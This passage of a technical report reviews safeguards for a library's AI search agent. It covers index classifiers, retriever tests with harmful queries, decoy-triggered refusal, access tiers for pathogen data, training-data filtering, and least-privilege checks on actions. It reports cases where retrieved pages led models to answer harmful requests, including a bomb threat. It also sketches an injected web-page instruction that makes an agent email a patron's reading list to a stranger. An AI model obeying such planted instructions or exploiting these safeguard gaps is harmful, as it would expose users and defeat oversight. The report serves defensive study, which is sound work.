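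4. Staff review uncertain cases before the passages become searchable.

The operator classifies each passage once instead of at every search, but it has to reclassify passages when it changes the policy or finds a fault in the classifier, and it needs the stored version and date to do so.

The main weakness is the classifier's accuracy on pages. Nawal and colleagues ran Llama Guard over all 1,498 of their pages without showing it any request. It flagged 39.4% of the pages that most directly enabled harm, so an index filter built on it would have missed about three in five. It also flagged 18.8% of the pages that opposed the harmful act. Both rates were higher in the test tabulated above, at 53.7% and 37.0% on nearly the same pages, presumably because the researchers presented the pages to the classifier differently. A classifier's published error rate may therefore not hold under an operator's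 own prompt.

At every level from opposing to enabling, the most common label was S8, Llama Guard's code for intellectual property. The classifier may therefore have flagged some pages because they contained copyrighted text, not because they were dangerous. An operator should store the category along with the "safe" or "unsafe" label. Otherwise it would lose this distinction and might hide song lyrics from patrons as if they were dangerous.

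The classifier flagged only two of the 488 trivia pages. At that rate, a library that labelled 100,000 general articles would have about 400 to review, which is manageable. But the flags would cluster in subjects such as toxicology and crime, where pages that warn people about a danger resemble pages that cause one. School filters made a similar mistake with pages about condoms and safe sex.

Labeling documents one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations, however good the classifier is. Judd (2026), in a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, warns that individually low-risk biological records can reveal dangerous characteristics of a pathogen, or identify a person, when combined. Search agents are built to combine documents, so only safeguards that check the agent's whole run or its finished answer can catch a dangerous combination.

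### What retrievers return for harmful queries

Labels have no effect until the retriever uses them. In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) tested six retrievers and found little sign that they avoid harmful passages on their own, even though developers now often build retrievers from language models that have had safety training.

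The researchers used a language model to write one harmful passage for each of 520 harmful requests, and mixed the passages into a copy of English Wikipedia. Then they gave each retriever the 520 requests and checked whether it returned the matching passage. For comparison, they tested the retrievers on ordinary factual questions, including a set called Natural Questions.

| Retriever | Underlying language model | Matching harmful passage ranked first | Matching harmful passage in top five | Correct passage ranked first, Natural Questions |
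|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | None | 16% | 34% | 45% |
| Contriever | None | 50% | 72% | 41% |
| LLM2Vec | Safety-trained | 61% | 82% | 51% |
| Promptriever | Safety-trained | 49% | 78% | 50% |
| NV-Embed | Not safety-trained | 59% | 78% | 60% |
| BGE-en-icl | Not safety-trained | 53% | 78% | 63% |

The two retrievers built on safety-trained models ranked the matching harmful passage first for 55% of requests on average, compared with 56% for the two built on other language models. BehnamGhader and colleagues conclude that safety training transfers poorly to retrieval. This makes sense, because a retriever scores every passage and must rank one first, with no way to decline a request.

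Retrievers that were better at ordinary questions tended to be better at harmful ones. DPR looks like an exception, since it did slightly better than Contriever on Natural Questions but found the right harmful passage a third as often. This is probably because it handles text unlike Wikipedia poorly, not because it filters out harmful content, and an operator couldn't rely on that weakness for safety.

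The test also shows that a low proportion of harmful passages in an index offers little protection. Harmful passages made up a tiny fraction of the collection, yet five of the six retrievers returned one as the top result for more than 90% of the requests, though not always the matching one. An operator that estimates its risk from a random sample of its index will therefore underestimate what a malicious user can find.

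BehnamGhader and colleagues then gave the retrieved passages to three language models. With ten passages in its input, Llama3-8B-Instruct, which has had safety training, gave answers that Llama Guard flagged as harmful for 67.12% of the requests. The model is small and old by current standards. The passages were also written to fit the requests, and BehnamGhader and colleagues note that retrievers may favour text that language models wrote. Real web pages might match less neatly. The 67% is therefore better read as a warning about what an unfiltered index can do than as a forecast for a commercial agent. (Whether answers become safer once an operator removes such pages is the subject of the next section.)

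### Excluding or demoting labelled passages

The simpler way to use a label is to exclude documents by it. *Agent-Orchestrated Adaptive RAG* (2026) stores each document's type with its vector and can restrict a search to one type, such as incident reports, before ranking by similarity. It does this to improve relevance, but the same mechanism can exclude everything labelled hazardous.

If the software excludes labelled passages before ranking, the agent gets a full list but no sign of the omissions, as with the Google results that Edelman studied. If it retrieves ten passages and then removes six, it can report the number removed, but the agent has only four to work with. An operator can give the agent both a full list and the count by retrieving extra passages, removing the labelled ones and reporting how many were removed.

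*RAGOps* (2025), a guide to running RAG systems, describes a filter between the retriever and the model that modifies a passage instead of removing it. For example, the filter could cut the quantities from an article about a poisoning and keep the symptoms and treatment advice. This would reduce overblocking, but the filter would have to find the dangerous sentences, which is harder than classifying the whole passage.

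Demotion uses the classifier's probability and needs no firm cut-off. The software lowers a passage's similarity score *s* in proportion to *p*, the estimated probability that the passage is harmful:

adjusted score = *s* − *λp*,

where *λ* sets how strict the operator wants to be. Suppose a query returns five harmless pages with scores of 0.60, 0.58, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.50. It also returns a harmful page with a score of 0.80 and a probability of 0.9, and a poison centre's advice page with a score of 0.79 that the classifier wrongly gives a probability of 0.5. With *λ* at 0.4, the harmful page falls to 0.44 and seventh place, while the advice page falls to 0.59 and stays second. A filter that excluded everything at 0.5 or above would have removed both.

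An agent that reads ten results still receives the harmful page, and good alternatives may not exist. If the query uses slang that few reliable pages contain, the harmless pages might score only 0.30, and the harmful page, at 0.44, would again be near the top. Raising *λ* far enough to prevent this would also push the poison centre's page far down the results. Demotion is therefore reasonable for unreliable or low-quality pages, because reading one does limited damage and the agent can compare it with others. The operator has to exclude material that must not reach the model at all.

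### Decoy documents that trigger a refusal

The filters described so far try to keep harmful text out of the results. Buonocore and Parimbelli do the opposite in Retrieval Augmented Rejection (RAR), which plants marked decoys in the index and refuses any question that retrieves enough of them:

1. The operator writes decoys, which are short texts describing a malicious intent. They don't need to contain any working instructions.
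2. It adds them to the index among the ordinary documents, and marks each one as a decoy in the stored label.
3. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector and retrieves the *k* nearest documents, as it would for any search.
4. It counts the decoys, *d*, and notes the rank of the highest one.
5. If the share *d*/*k* or the rank reaches a set threshold, the system refuses the question. Otherwise, the question goes to the language model.

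Buonocore and Parimbelli set the share threshold at one half and the rank threshold at first place, but they don't specify whether a question must reach both to be refused. Here is how three questions might fare in the library with *k* = 5 (the results are invented):

| Question | Results in order | Share of decoys | Decoy first? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix? | Page, decoy, page, page, decoy | 40% | No | Goes ahead |
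| Which cleaning products would make my flatmate ill without anyone noticing? | Decoy, decoy, page, decoy, page | 60% | Yes | Refused |
| How do poisoners in Victorian novels use household products? | Decoy, page, page, decoy, page | 40% | Yes | Refused if one threshold is enough |

The software should also remove the decoys from the first question's results before the model reads them. This leaves three pages unless the software retrieves a few extra.

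For the test, an uncensored model wrote a decoy for each of 98 subtopics in HarmfulQA, a collection of 1,960 potentially harmful questions. Buonocore and Parimbelli held back a tenth of each subtopic for testing, and compared RAR with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own refusals and with Llama Guard:

| Safeguard | Unsafe questions blocked | Safe questions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAR | 88.8% | 73.0% | 0.788 |
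| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4% | 93.3% | 0.822 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.5% | 97.8% | 0.779 |
| RAR, then Claude | 90.8% | 71.9% | 0.790 |

RAR blocked the most unsafe questions of any single safeguard, but it also blocked more than a quarter of the safe ones. Claude had the best F1, a score that balances the two kinds of error. Claude alone let through 30.6% of unsafe questions, RAR alone let through 11.2%, and the two combined let through 9.2%. If their mistakes had been independent, the combination would have let through only 3.4% (0.306 × 0.112). This is correlated failure, in which two safeguards miss the same cases, so adding the second helps less than its error rate suggests.

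A library that added RAR would wrongly decline many more legitimate questions. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 questions are harmful. At these rates, Claude alone would stop about 7 of them and wrongly decline about 670 legitimate questions. Adding RAR would stop about 2 more and raise the number wrongly declined to about 2,800. The true number would probably be lower, because the safe questions in the test were on the same subjects as the unsafe ones, while most library questions are on other subjects.

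The figure for blocked unsafe questions is probably too high. The decoys covered exactly the subtopics the test questions came from, and Buonocore and Parimbelli chose their thresholds after looking at the test results. They acknowledge that RAR is only as good as its collection of decoys, and a harmful intent that nobody has described would not trigger it.

The method still has practical advantages. Staff can respond to a new scam by adding a decoy the same day, without retraining anything, and can trace every refusal to the decoy that caused it. Such tracing would have helped the librarians who had to puzzle over errors from Summon Research Assistant.

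The test sent users' questions straight to the index, but a search agent usually writes its own queries. If the agent turns the flatmate question into "chloramine gas exposure symptoms", the query loses the malicious part and may not retrieve the decoys. An agent's operator should run the decoy check on the user's own words, before the agent writes any queries. The operator also needs its own index, since it can't plant decoys in Google's.

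### Safe-search settings in a rented service

An operator that rents its search has to use the vendor's settings. Google Cloud's documentation for Agent Search, a service for building AI applications, describes a "safe_search" setting that a programmer turns on or off in each search request. It filters explicit results, such as pornography, violence and gore, from images, videos and websites. It has no intermediate level like the blur setting in Google's consumer search. Google says the filters are not 100% accurate and gives no error rates.

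The filter isn't available for private content (the operator's own documents), so a library that loaded its archives into Agent Search would have to label and filter them itself. Few archives contain much pornography, but historical newspapers and court records contain plenty of violence. A library serving children might want to treat some of it differently.

The service separately checks the summaries it writes, from both private content and websites, for derogatory, sexual, toxic or violent text. This check runs even when "safe_search" is off. When the service withholds a summary because of a potential policy violation, it gives that reason in a field that software can read. The library's agent could then fall back on ordinary search results, as Bing's AI features can. But the field doesn't show whether the question or the summary triggered the filter, so staff would still have to find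 the cause.

None of these settings would do much about the cleaning products question, because its risks don't involve explicit content. They also wouldn't catch false claims or planted instructions. They filter pornography and gore, so an operator would mislead its board by describing them as a general safety filter. Domain lists, which OpenAI and Anthropic offer in their search tools, are a separate control.

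### Different results for different users

A document can be appropriate for one user but not for another. An index can store with each document a list of the groups allowed to read it. The search request includes the user's groups, and the index returns only documents those groups may read. A library could use this to keep staff files from patrons, or to limit an expensive database to members of a university.

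The agent must search with the patron's permissions rather than its own. If it uses a single account that can read everything, the index can't apply different limits to a teenager and the head librarian, and the only remaining protection is the model's discretion. Saved results cause a similar problem if the software reuses an answer it prepared for someone with wider access.

Biology has the most developed proposals for sorting dangerous information this way. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, recommend access restrictions on a narrow set of pathogen data that could help someone misuse AI, and open access to almost everything else. A related paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), matches five Biosecurity Data Levels to possible controls:

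| Level | Access | Examples of added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Open, with optional monitoring | None |
| BDL-1 | Managed access | Audit logs, limits on download volume, a stated purpose |
| BDL-2 | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, detection of unusual use across institutions |
| BDL-3 | Approval for each use | Work inside a secure research environment, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, records of where data came from |

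In a secure research environment, approved users bring their software to the data, and only checked results can leave. The decoys are records that no legitimate researcher should need, so opening one alerts the people who manage the data to possible misuse. They resemble the decoys in RAR but serve a different purpose.

These proposals concern new data that people might use to train biological AI models, but much of the design would also work for documents in a search index. An agent could run inside the secure environment on behalf of an approved researcher, and an output filter could check its answer before the answer left that environment. The group lists in the index could record the same levels. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies a similar approach to software and gives guidance on verifying users' identities and judging whether they are legitimate.

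The limits of managed access would carry over too. Yassif, a biosecurity expert writing for NTI, argues that trying to remove infectious disease data that is already public would probably be futile and could harm research and public health. Managed access is promising in biology because most of the data for future biological models doesn't exist yet. It is less promising for a library agent that can search the open web, because restricting an article in its own index achieves little if the agent can fetch a free copy elsewhere.

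Governments have not settled how to do this. Jaspreet Pannu (2025), a co-author of the Bloomfield paper, asked Congress in December 2025 to have the White House's science office develop targeted controls on biological data. Pannu told Axios, in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), that there was still no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks. In June 2026, members of Congress introduced a bill to give American researchers easier access to biological data, according to NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026). Judd argues that controlling data and easing access to it depend on each other, because gathering federal data in one place without tiers of access would create a single target.

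Access rules also cause delays. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* reports that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to consider requests for genetic data, and that scientists find it difficult or impossible to appeal. It proposes guaranteed deadlines and a neutral body to hear appeals.

Even short delays could do harm in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that scientists shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020, and that vaccine makers were using early data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Bloomfield and colleagues would let expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak, but in January 2020 nobody knew how serious COVID-19 would be, and a panel might not yet have met. A hospital library whose agent hides toxicology papers from most staff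 could face a similar delay, on a smaller scale, when a poisoned patient arrives at night. It would need someone on duty who could lift the restriction within minutes, and a log so others could review the decision later.

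## Whether removing harmful pages makes answers safer

Retrievers readily return harmful passages to people who ask for them. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 indicate that removing those passages makes answers safer when the request depends on a fact the model doesn't have. The benefit is much smaller when the model can supply the harmful information itself, and some models are more likely to do so when given even a harmless page on the subject.

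### Unsafe answers from safe documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered every question twice, once without documents and once with the five English Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched the question's wording. Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of the classifier discussed above, labeled the answers safe or unsafe. Most models gave many more unsafe answers with documents. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

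To find out whether the documents were to blame, An and colleagues had Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B read the retrieved paragraphs. They counted a set of five as unsafe if both models objected to at least one paragraph in it. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe, and most of those concerned malware. The other 94.7% were safe, yet they led to most of the unsafe answers:

| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | Unsafe answers, safe documents | Unsafe answers, unsafe documents | Share of unsafe answers that followed safe documents |
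|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 63.6% |

Llama-3-8B was four times as likely to answer unsafely when it had unsafe documents, but safe documents were so much more common that they account for over four-fifths of its unsafe answers. We can use these figures to estimate what a perfect index filter would achieve. The model's overall rate is an average of its rates for the two kinds of document set, weighted by how common each kind is:

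0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%.

The model's rate of unsafe answers would fall to 7.9% if a filter replaced every unsafe set of documents with a safe one and the affected questions then got unsafe answers as often as the others. That is about a seventh fewer unsafe answers, but still about 26 times as many as the model gave without documents. Under the same assumptions, GPT-4o's rate would fall from 12.8% to 11.4%.

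A filter might help more than this on the open web, where there is more harmful material to remove than on Wikipedia. The two judging models may also have missed some unsafe paragraphs, especially since a paragraph counted as unsafe only if both classified it that way. On the other hand, the questions that retrieved unsafe documents were mostly about malware, and models may answer such questions more readily regardless of what they have read.

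An and colleagues read a sample of unsafe answers that models gave after being shown safe paragraphs, and found two patterns. Sometimes the model repurposed the information, such as using an article about police GPS trackers to advise someone on evading pursuit. In other cases it added harmful details from its training, despite an instruction to use only the documents. A single paragraph was enough to change some models' behaviour, and more paragraphs tended to make it worse.

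Two models in the table, Gemma-7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, look like exceptions. Gemma-7B seems safe with documents because it was bad at using them. It declined 22.2% of ordinary questions even though the paragraphs it received contained the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered more of those questions correctly than any other model and still gave few unsafe answers, so retrieval doesn't have to make a model much less safe.

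### Taking away the page with the answer

A better test keeps the question the same and changes only the documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write harmful questions that a particular Wikipedia article answers. They put 346 of these to five open models under four conditions. The model received no documents, a set that included the article with the answer, a set on the same subject without the answer, or a random set on safe subjects such as arboretums. The table shows how often each model gave the correct harmful answer:

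| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same subject, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

On average, removing the article cut correct harmful answers from 66% to 12%, compared with 17% for models given no documents. This is the best evidence for index filtering. But the experiment removed the right article every time, and the remaining documents never repeated its answer. An operator searching the open web can't count on either condition.

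An answer that the table counts as incorrect can also be harmful, because a model without the article can give different instructions that are just as dangerous. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore had three safety classifiers judge the answers separately, and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of them did. Once the documents no longer contained the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe answers about as often as they did with no documents, or less often. Phi's rate stayed slightly above its no-document level, and Qwen's stayed well above. In one case, Qwen responded that the documents didn't explain how to disperse a chemical agent, then gave its own advice. With random documents, it responded only that the information was missing.

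The classifiers agreed only moderately, so the exact level of harm is uncertain, but each one showed broadly the same trends. The study also used only small open models and a single run. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because asking the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

Every model answered most safely when given random documents, partly because the models more often declined for lack of information. When Phi was asked how a certain text describes causing fatal car crashes and had no documents, it refused because the request was harmful, but when it had articles on gardening, it replied that they didn't cover the subject. A user who is refused for lack of information might succeed later, once the right page is in the index.

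An operator can't apply this result, because the irrelevant documents that make a model safe also make it useless. When An and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B random documents with ordinary questions, its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 0.3%.

### Pages that warn against the harm

If an index filter works well, the agent will mostly read pages that oppose a harmful act or discuss it neutrally. Nawal and colleagues tested whether such pages are safe for a model to read. They took 320 harmful requests and the web pages described earlier, which range from ones that oppose the act to ones that directly enable it. Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered under four conditions, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers supplied the page's address, so every condition with a page used the same one:

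| Condition | What the model receives | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The harmful request alone | 1.80 |
| Inline | The page's text and the request in one message | 2.47 |
| Agent | The page's address and the request in one message; the model fetches the page, then answers | 2.66 |
| DEFER | A message asking it to fetch the page, then a second message with the request | 2.44 |

The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% under Control to 47.1% under Agent. Most of the increase also appeared under Inline, where the model had the page's text in its input without fetching it. Fetching the page added a smaller amount.

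Nawal and colleagues then compared pages within the Agent condition:

| Page | Average score |
|---|---|
| No page (Control) | 1.80 |
| Unrelated to the request | 1.72 |
| On the subject, opposes the act | 2.25 |
| On the subject, neutral | 2.71 |
| On the subject, directly enables the act | 2.91 |

Pages that opposed the requested act reduced the safety of answers less than pages that enabled it, but answers were still less safe than with no page. Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat when it received only the request, but wrote one after it fetched a fire-safety page about evacuating a building and recording the details of a threat.

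Nawal and colleagues call this the Safe Source Paradox. The score rose by an average of 0.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. They report this as a 25% rise, but a percentage means little on a scale that starts at 1. Much of the average comes from the four Qwen models, whose scores rose by 0.70 on average. The other four models' scores rose by an average of 0.20, though Gemma's fell slightly. The rise was statistically reliable in five of the eight models.

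Nawal and colleagues suggest that a page on a harmful subject prompts the model to use what it already knows. To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite the opposing pages without the words for the harmful subject, while keeping the warnings. They then estimated the chance that the model would begin its reply with a refusal, based on the probabilities it gave to possible first words. For Qwen2.5-7B, the chance was 83% with no page, 77% with an unrelated page fetched in the same way, 18% with the original page and 65% with the rewritten one. The subject of the page therefore seems to matter more than the act of fetching it. They tested only two Qwen models, using requests for which the opposing page had already raised the score.

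They also removed each model's tendency to refuse and checked which requests it could fulfil from memory. With an opposing page in its input, the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B scored 4.15 on requests it could fulfil from memory and 2.25 on the rest. Filtering pages out of the index can't remove knowledge the model already has.

### Fetching before the request

The DEFER condition tests an easy change to the software. The model fetches the page in response to a harmless message and receives the real request only afterwards. Compared with Agent, this lowered the average score by 0.22 and helped in seven of the eight models.

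The extra message might have helped only by giving the model another chance to refuse. To check, Nawal and colleagues ran six models on enabling pages and added a harmless greeting before the usual combined request. The greeting lowered the score by 0.10, compared with 0.29 for fetching first. They conclude that a model is less likely to refuse a request after fetching a page for it. Fetching first also raised average accuracy on ordinary trivia questions from 68.5% to 85.0%, so this safeguard doesn't appear to make the agent less useful.

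It only suits some products, though. A library could use it when a patron pastes a link and asks about the page, or when a service always answers from the same document. An agent that chooses its own searches needs the request first to determine what to search for.

### Smaller effects in commercial models

The effects were mostly much smaller in six commercial models. Opposing pages raised the average score by 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.22 in DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 in two Gemini models.

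These figures leave out requests for copyrighted text, where opposing pages made four of the six models much safer, with scores falling by 1.75 to 3.38. Nawal and colleagues excluded these requests because the pages discussed copyright enforcement rather than the work the user wanted. That is reasonable, but including the requests would have reversed the overall result for some models.

Fetching first helped five of the six commercial models, which now included Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 3.5. The share of answers scoring 3 or more fell from 17.1% to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 11.7% to 4.3% for Claude, but rose from 23.1% to 32.7% for DeepSeek-V3. Operators should therefore test the change on their own models before relying on it.

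A model that refuses before it searches never reads a page. When Nawal and colleagues made fetching optional, Qwen2.5-3B tried to fetch a page for 85.1% of harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.7% and o4-mini for 1.4%. None of these models is current, so an operator can't use these results to estimate how large the effect of removing harmful pages would be in a commercial agent today.

### Does the content of the pages matter?

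Yu and colleagues found that their agents refused less often once they could retrieve, and concluded that the loss of safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself". That seems to contradict the other studies, in which the choice of page made a large difference.

The conflict mostly disappears because Yu and colleagues tested only whether the number of documents and the quality of the search affect safety. They gave a small Llama model either one document or up to ten in each of four rounds of searching. They also improved its queries, which raised the share of the right documents it found in a fact-checking test from 16.8% to 49.7%. Neither change affected safety much beyond the drop that came with the first document. But they didn't vary the subject of the documents or whether the documents contained the harmful answer, and the fact-checking test didn't measure whether the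 improved searches found more harmful pages.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* and the study by Nawal and colleagues agree on how harmless pages about a harmful subject affected the three models that both tested. Such pages clearly made Qwen2.5-7B less safe, while Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B stayed close to their safety level without documents. Much of the studies' apparent disagreement about these pages therefore comes from averaging over different models.

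The requests differed too. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for facts, which removing a page can withhold, and deliberately left out requests to write harmful content. Nawal and colleagues included requests for threats and disinformation. A model can write these without looking anything up, so removing pages can't do much to stop it from writing a threat.

Nawal and colleagues found that enabling pages raised the average score by 1.11 over having no page, while opposing pages raised it by 0.45. As a rough estimate, replacing every enabling page with an opposing one would therefore undo about 60% of the harm that retrieval added. The true share could be higher or lower because the two kinds of page also differ in length, source and other ways that the researchers couldn't control.

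### What the filters achieved

These comparisons assume that someone has already sorted the pages correctly. The document filter tested alongside the *SafeSearch* training method barely helped on the first set of harmful requests and did little better on the other two, where the share of harmful answers fell from 36.3% to 35.2% and from 87.3% to 85.7%. Drops that small could be chance variation between runs. An and colleagues found that few Wikipedia documents are unsafe, which helps explain why the filter made so little difference.

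Nawal and colleagues tested filters on real web pages, using Llama Guard 3 for the first three checks below:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Check the page alone | Flagged 39.4% of enabling pages and 18.8% of opposing ones |
| Check the request and page together | Flagged 86.1% of pairs with an openly harmful request, 35.0% when a neutral request replaced it, and none of 488 harmless pairs |
| Check the finished answer | Cut harmful answers from 46.4% to 5.1% |
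| Replace the page with a summary | Cut the rise in average score over Control from 0.92 to 0.58 |
| Return only the five most relevant passages | Cut the rise in average score over Control from 0.92 to 0.88 |

The page check is the closest of these to an index filter, and its miss rate matters more when several pages could help a user do harm. Suppose three enabling pages match a query, and the filter catches each one independently 39.4% of the time. The chance that it catches all three is 0.394³, or about 6%, so at least one gets through 94% of the time. In general, if the filter catches a share *c* of enabling pages and *n* of them match the query, the chance that at least one gets through is

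1 − *cⁿ*.

To keep the chance of missing at least one of three harmful pages to 10%, the filter would have to catch 96.5% of such pages. Even if the three pages were identical, and so passed or failed together, they would get through 60.6% of the time.

The large apparent improvement from checking the request and page together comes mostly from the request, as the earlier breakdown of this test showed. Llama Guard flagged only 78.2% of the pairs in which it had flagged the request alone but not the page alone, so adding a harmless-looking page can make the classifier miss a harmful request.

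The drop to 35.0% with a neutral request overstates the number of misses, because about half of the pages opposed the harmful act and arguably deserved to pass. But the classifier also flagged fewer than half of the pages that enabled it, so if a patron asked the library's agent to summarise a dangerous page, this check would miss it more often than not.

The answer check had the largest measured effect on harmful answers. It cut the harmful-answer rate in the Agent condition to 5.1%, close to the 3.6% left when the same check ran on models given no page. Adding the check to DEFER left 4.3%. Its false-positive rate was 21% to 25% in the Agent condition, against 7% to 9% with no page. Every request in this test was harmful, so the false positives were presumably refusals or mild answers that Llama Guard flagged anyway. The rate therefore doesn't measure how often the check would block an answer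 to an ordinary patron.

Summaries and short passages didn't solve the problem, because both keep the subject of the page. The summaries removed about a third of the added harm on average, though they slightly increased the share of harmful answers from Phi-4-mini. Selecting the passages that best matched the harmful request, as a retriever normally does, had almost no effect.

### Leaving dangerous facts out of the model

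If the main limit on index filtering is what the model already knows, developers could try to keep dangerous facts out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with and some without documents on biology that someone could misuse. They tested the models on related but harmless knowledge, so that the test itself wouldn't spread anything dangerous.

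Their filter works in two stages:

1. A language model draws up a list of key terms from 24,453 biology documents. Software keeps any training document that contains fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of the total.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that it judges to be on the unwanted subject. The strictest version of the filter skips this stage and removes all of them.

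The strictest version removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The version with the classifier removed 4.96% in the final phase, so the classifier kept nearly half of the documents that the word list caught. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two sets of biology questions, with no apparent loss of ability on unrelated subjects. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the filtered subject, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain.

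The safeguard failed, however, when the models could read the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models performed well when their input included the relevant abstract, as it would if a search agent found the right page. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns that online retrieval limits what safeguards applied during training can guarantee.

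A second method, circuit breaking, helped with this. It trains the model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual internal activity, which makes the text hard for the model to use. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer even when given the abstract. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

Filtering the training data and filtering the index therefore depend on each other:

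| | The agent can reach a page with the facts | The agent can't reach such a page |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the facts | The agent can use either source | The model can still answer from memory, and a harmless page may prompt it to |
| The model doesn't know the facts | The agent can take them from the page | The agent can't supply them unless it works them out |

Only the bottom-right case withholds the information without relying on refusal or an output filter. That case is realistic for a narrow set of specialised facts that the public web doesn't contain, but not for the patron's question about cleaning products, because the answer is common knowledge and appears in a lot of useful text.

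O'Brien and colleagues point out that an agent adds little by finding a dangerous fact that is easy to find online, because the user could have searched for it directly. This argument is fair for a single page but weaker when an agent collects facts from many pages and explains how they fit together, work that would take most people much longer.

Some users have good reasons to want the facts. For models that a company runs on its own servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving the knowledge out of the model and keeping it in a database that only trusted users can search. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) instead suggests giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a full one. The database seems easier to manage because the company can change one person's access or correct a document without retraining a model. It would also fit the graded access that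 biosecurity researchers have proposed for pathogen data.

Filtering training data probably won't stop behaviour that doesn't depend on specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that removed toxic and other harmful text from training data. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as insulting people or complying with harmful requests. If so, filtering training data has the same weakness as filtering the index when a user asks for a threat or disinformation.

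The experiments used small models that had no training as chat assistants, and tested them with multiple-choice questions, which are very different from a long research project. A library that rents a model can't filter the model's training data in any case. It could ask the vendor what was filtered out, but may not learn much. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading developers had mentioned such filtering by August 2025, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked that it worked.

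## Limiting what the agent's tools can reach and do

Filters on queries, pages and answers check text, but the text may not show whether the agent has permission to act. Suppose the library's agent sends an email that reads, "Here is the reading list you asked for." If the patron asked for the email, it is fine. If the agent was following an instruction on a web page to send the list to a stranger, the same words show the stranger what the patron has been reading. A content filter would pass both emails. To tell them apart, the library's software has to track where the instruction came from and what the patron agreed to.

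### The argument for least privilege

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, build a general argument on this difference:

1. Harmful content does damage through what it says. The same disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it, so developers can train a model to recognise such text and refuse to write it.
2. A harmful action does damage because the agent uses more authority than the user granted, or because it obeys an untrusted source such as a web page.
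3. Neither the user's grant nor the source of the instruction appears in the agent's output. A command to delete account 7731 looks the same whether or not the user authorised it.
4. Training on outputs therefore can't teach a model which actions are authorised. The model learns which words tend to accompany attacks instead.
5. Refusal is also too blunt, because it blocks the whole action. Usually the agent should do the task, but with no more authority than the user granted.
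6. Software outside the model should therefore hold a record of the grant and check each action against it.

The proposal would in effect replace refusal with least privilege, an old computer security rule that each component should have only the permissions its task needs.

Li and Zhao count an action *a* as safe only if it passes three tests:

*S*(*a*) = *C*(*a*) ∧ *R*(*a*) ∧ *B*(*a*),

where ∧ means "and". *C* holds if the action does what the user intended, *R* if it stays within the authority the user granted, and *B* if it doesn't obey an attacker. Suppose a patron asks which books are overdue. The agent downloads the whole account, including the patron's address and borrowing history, and then answers correctly. The action passes *C* and *B* but fails *R*. A test that records only whether the agent refused or complied would count it as a success.

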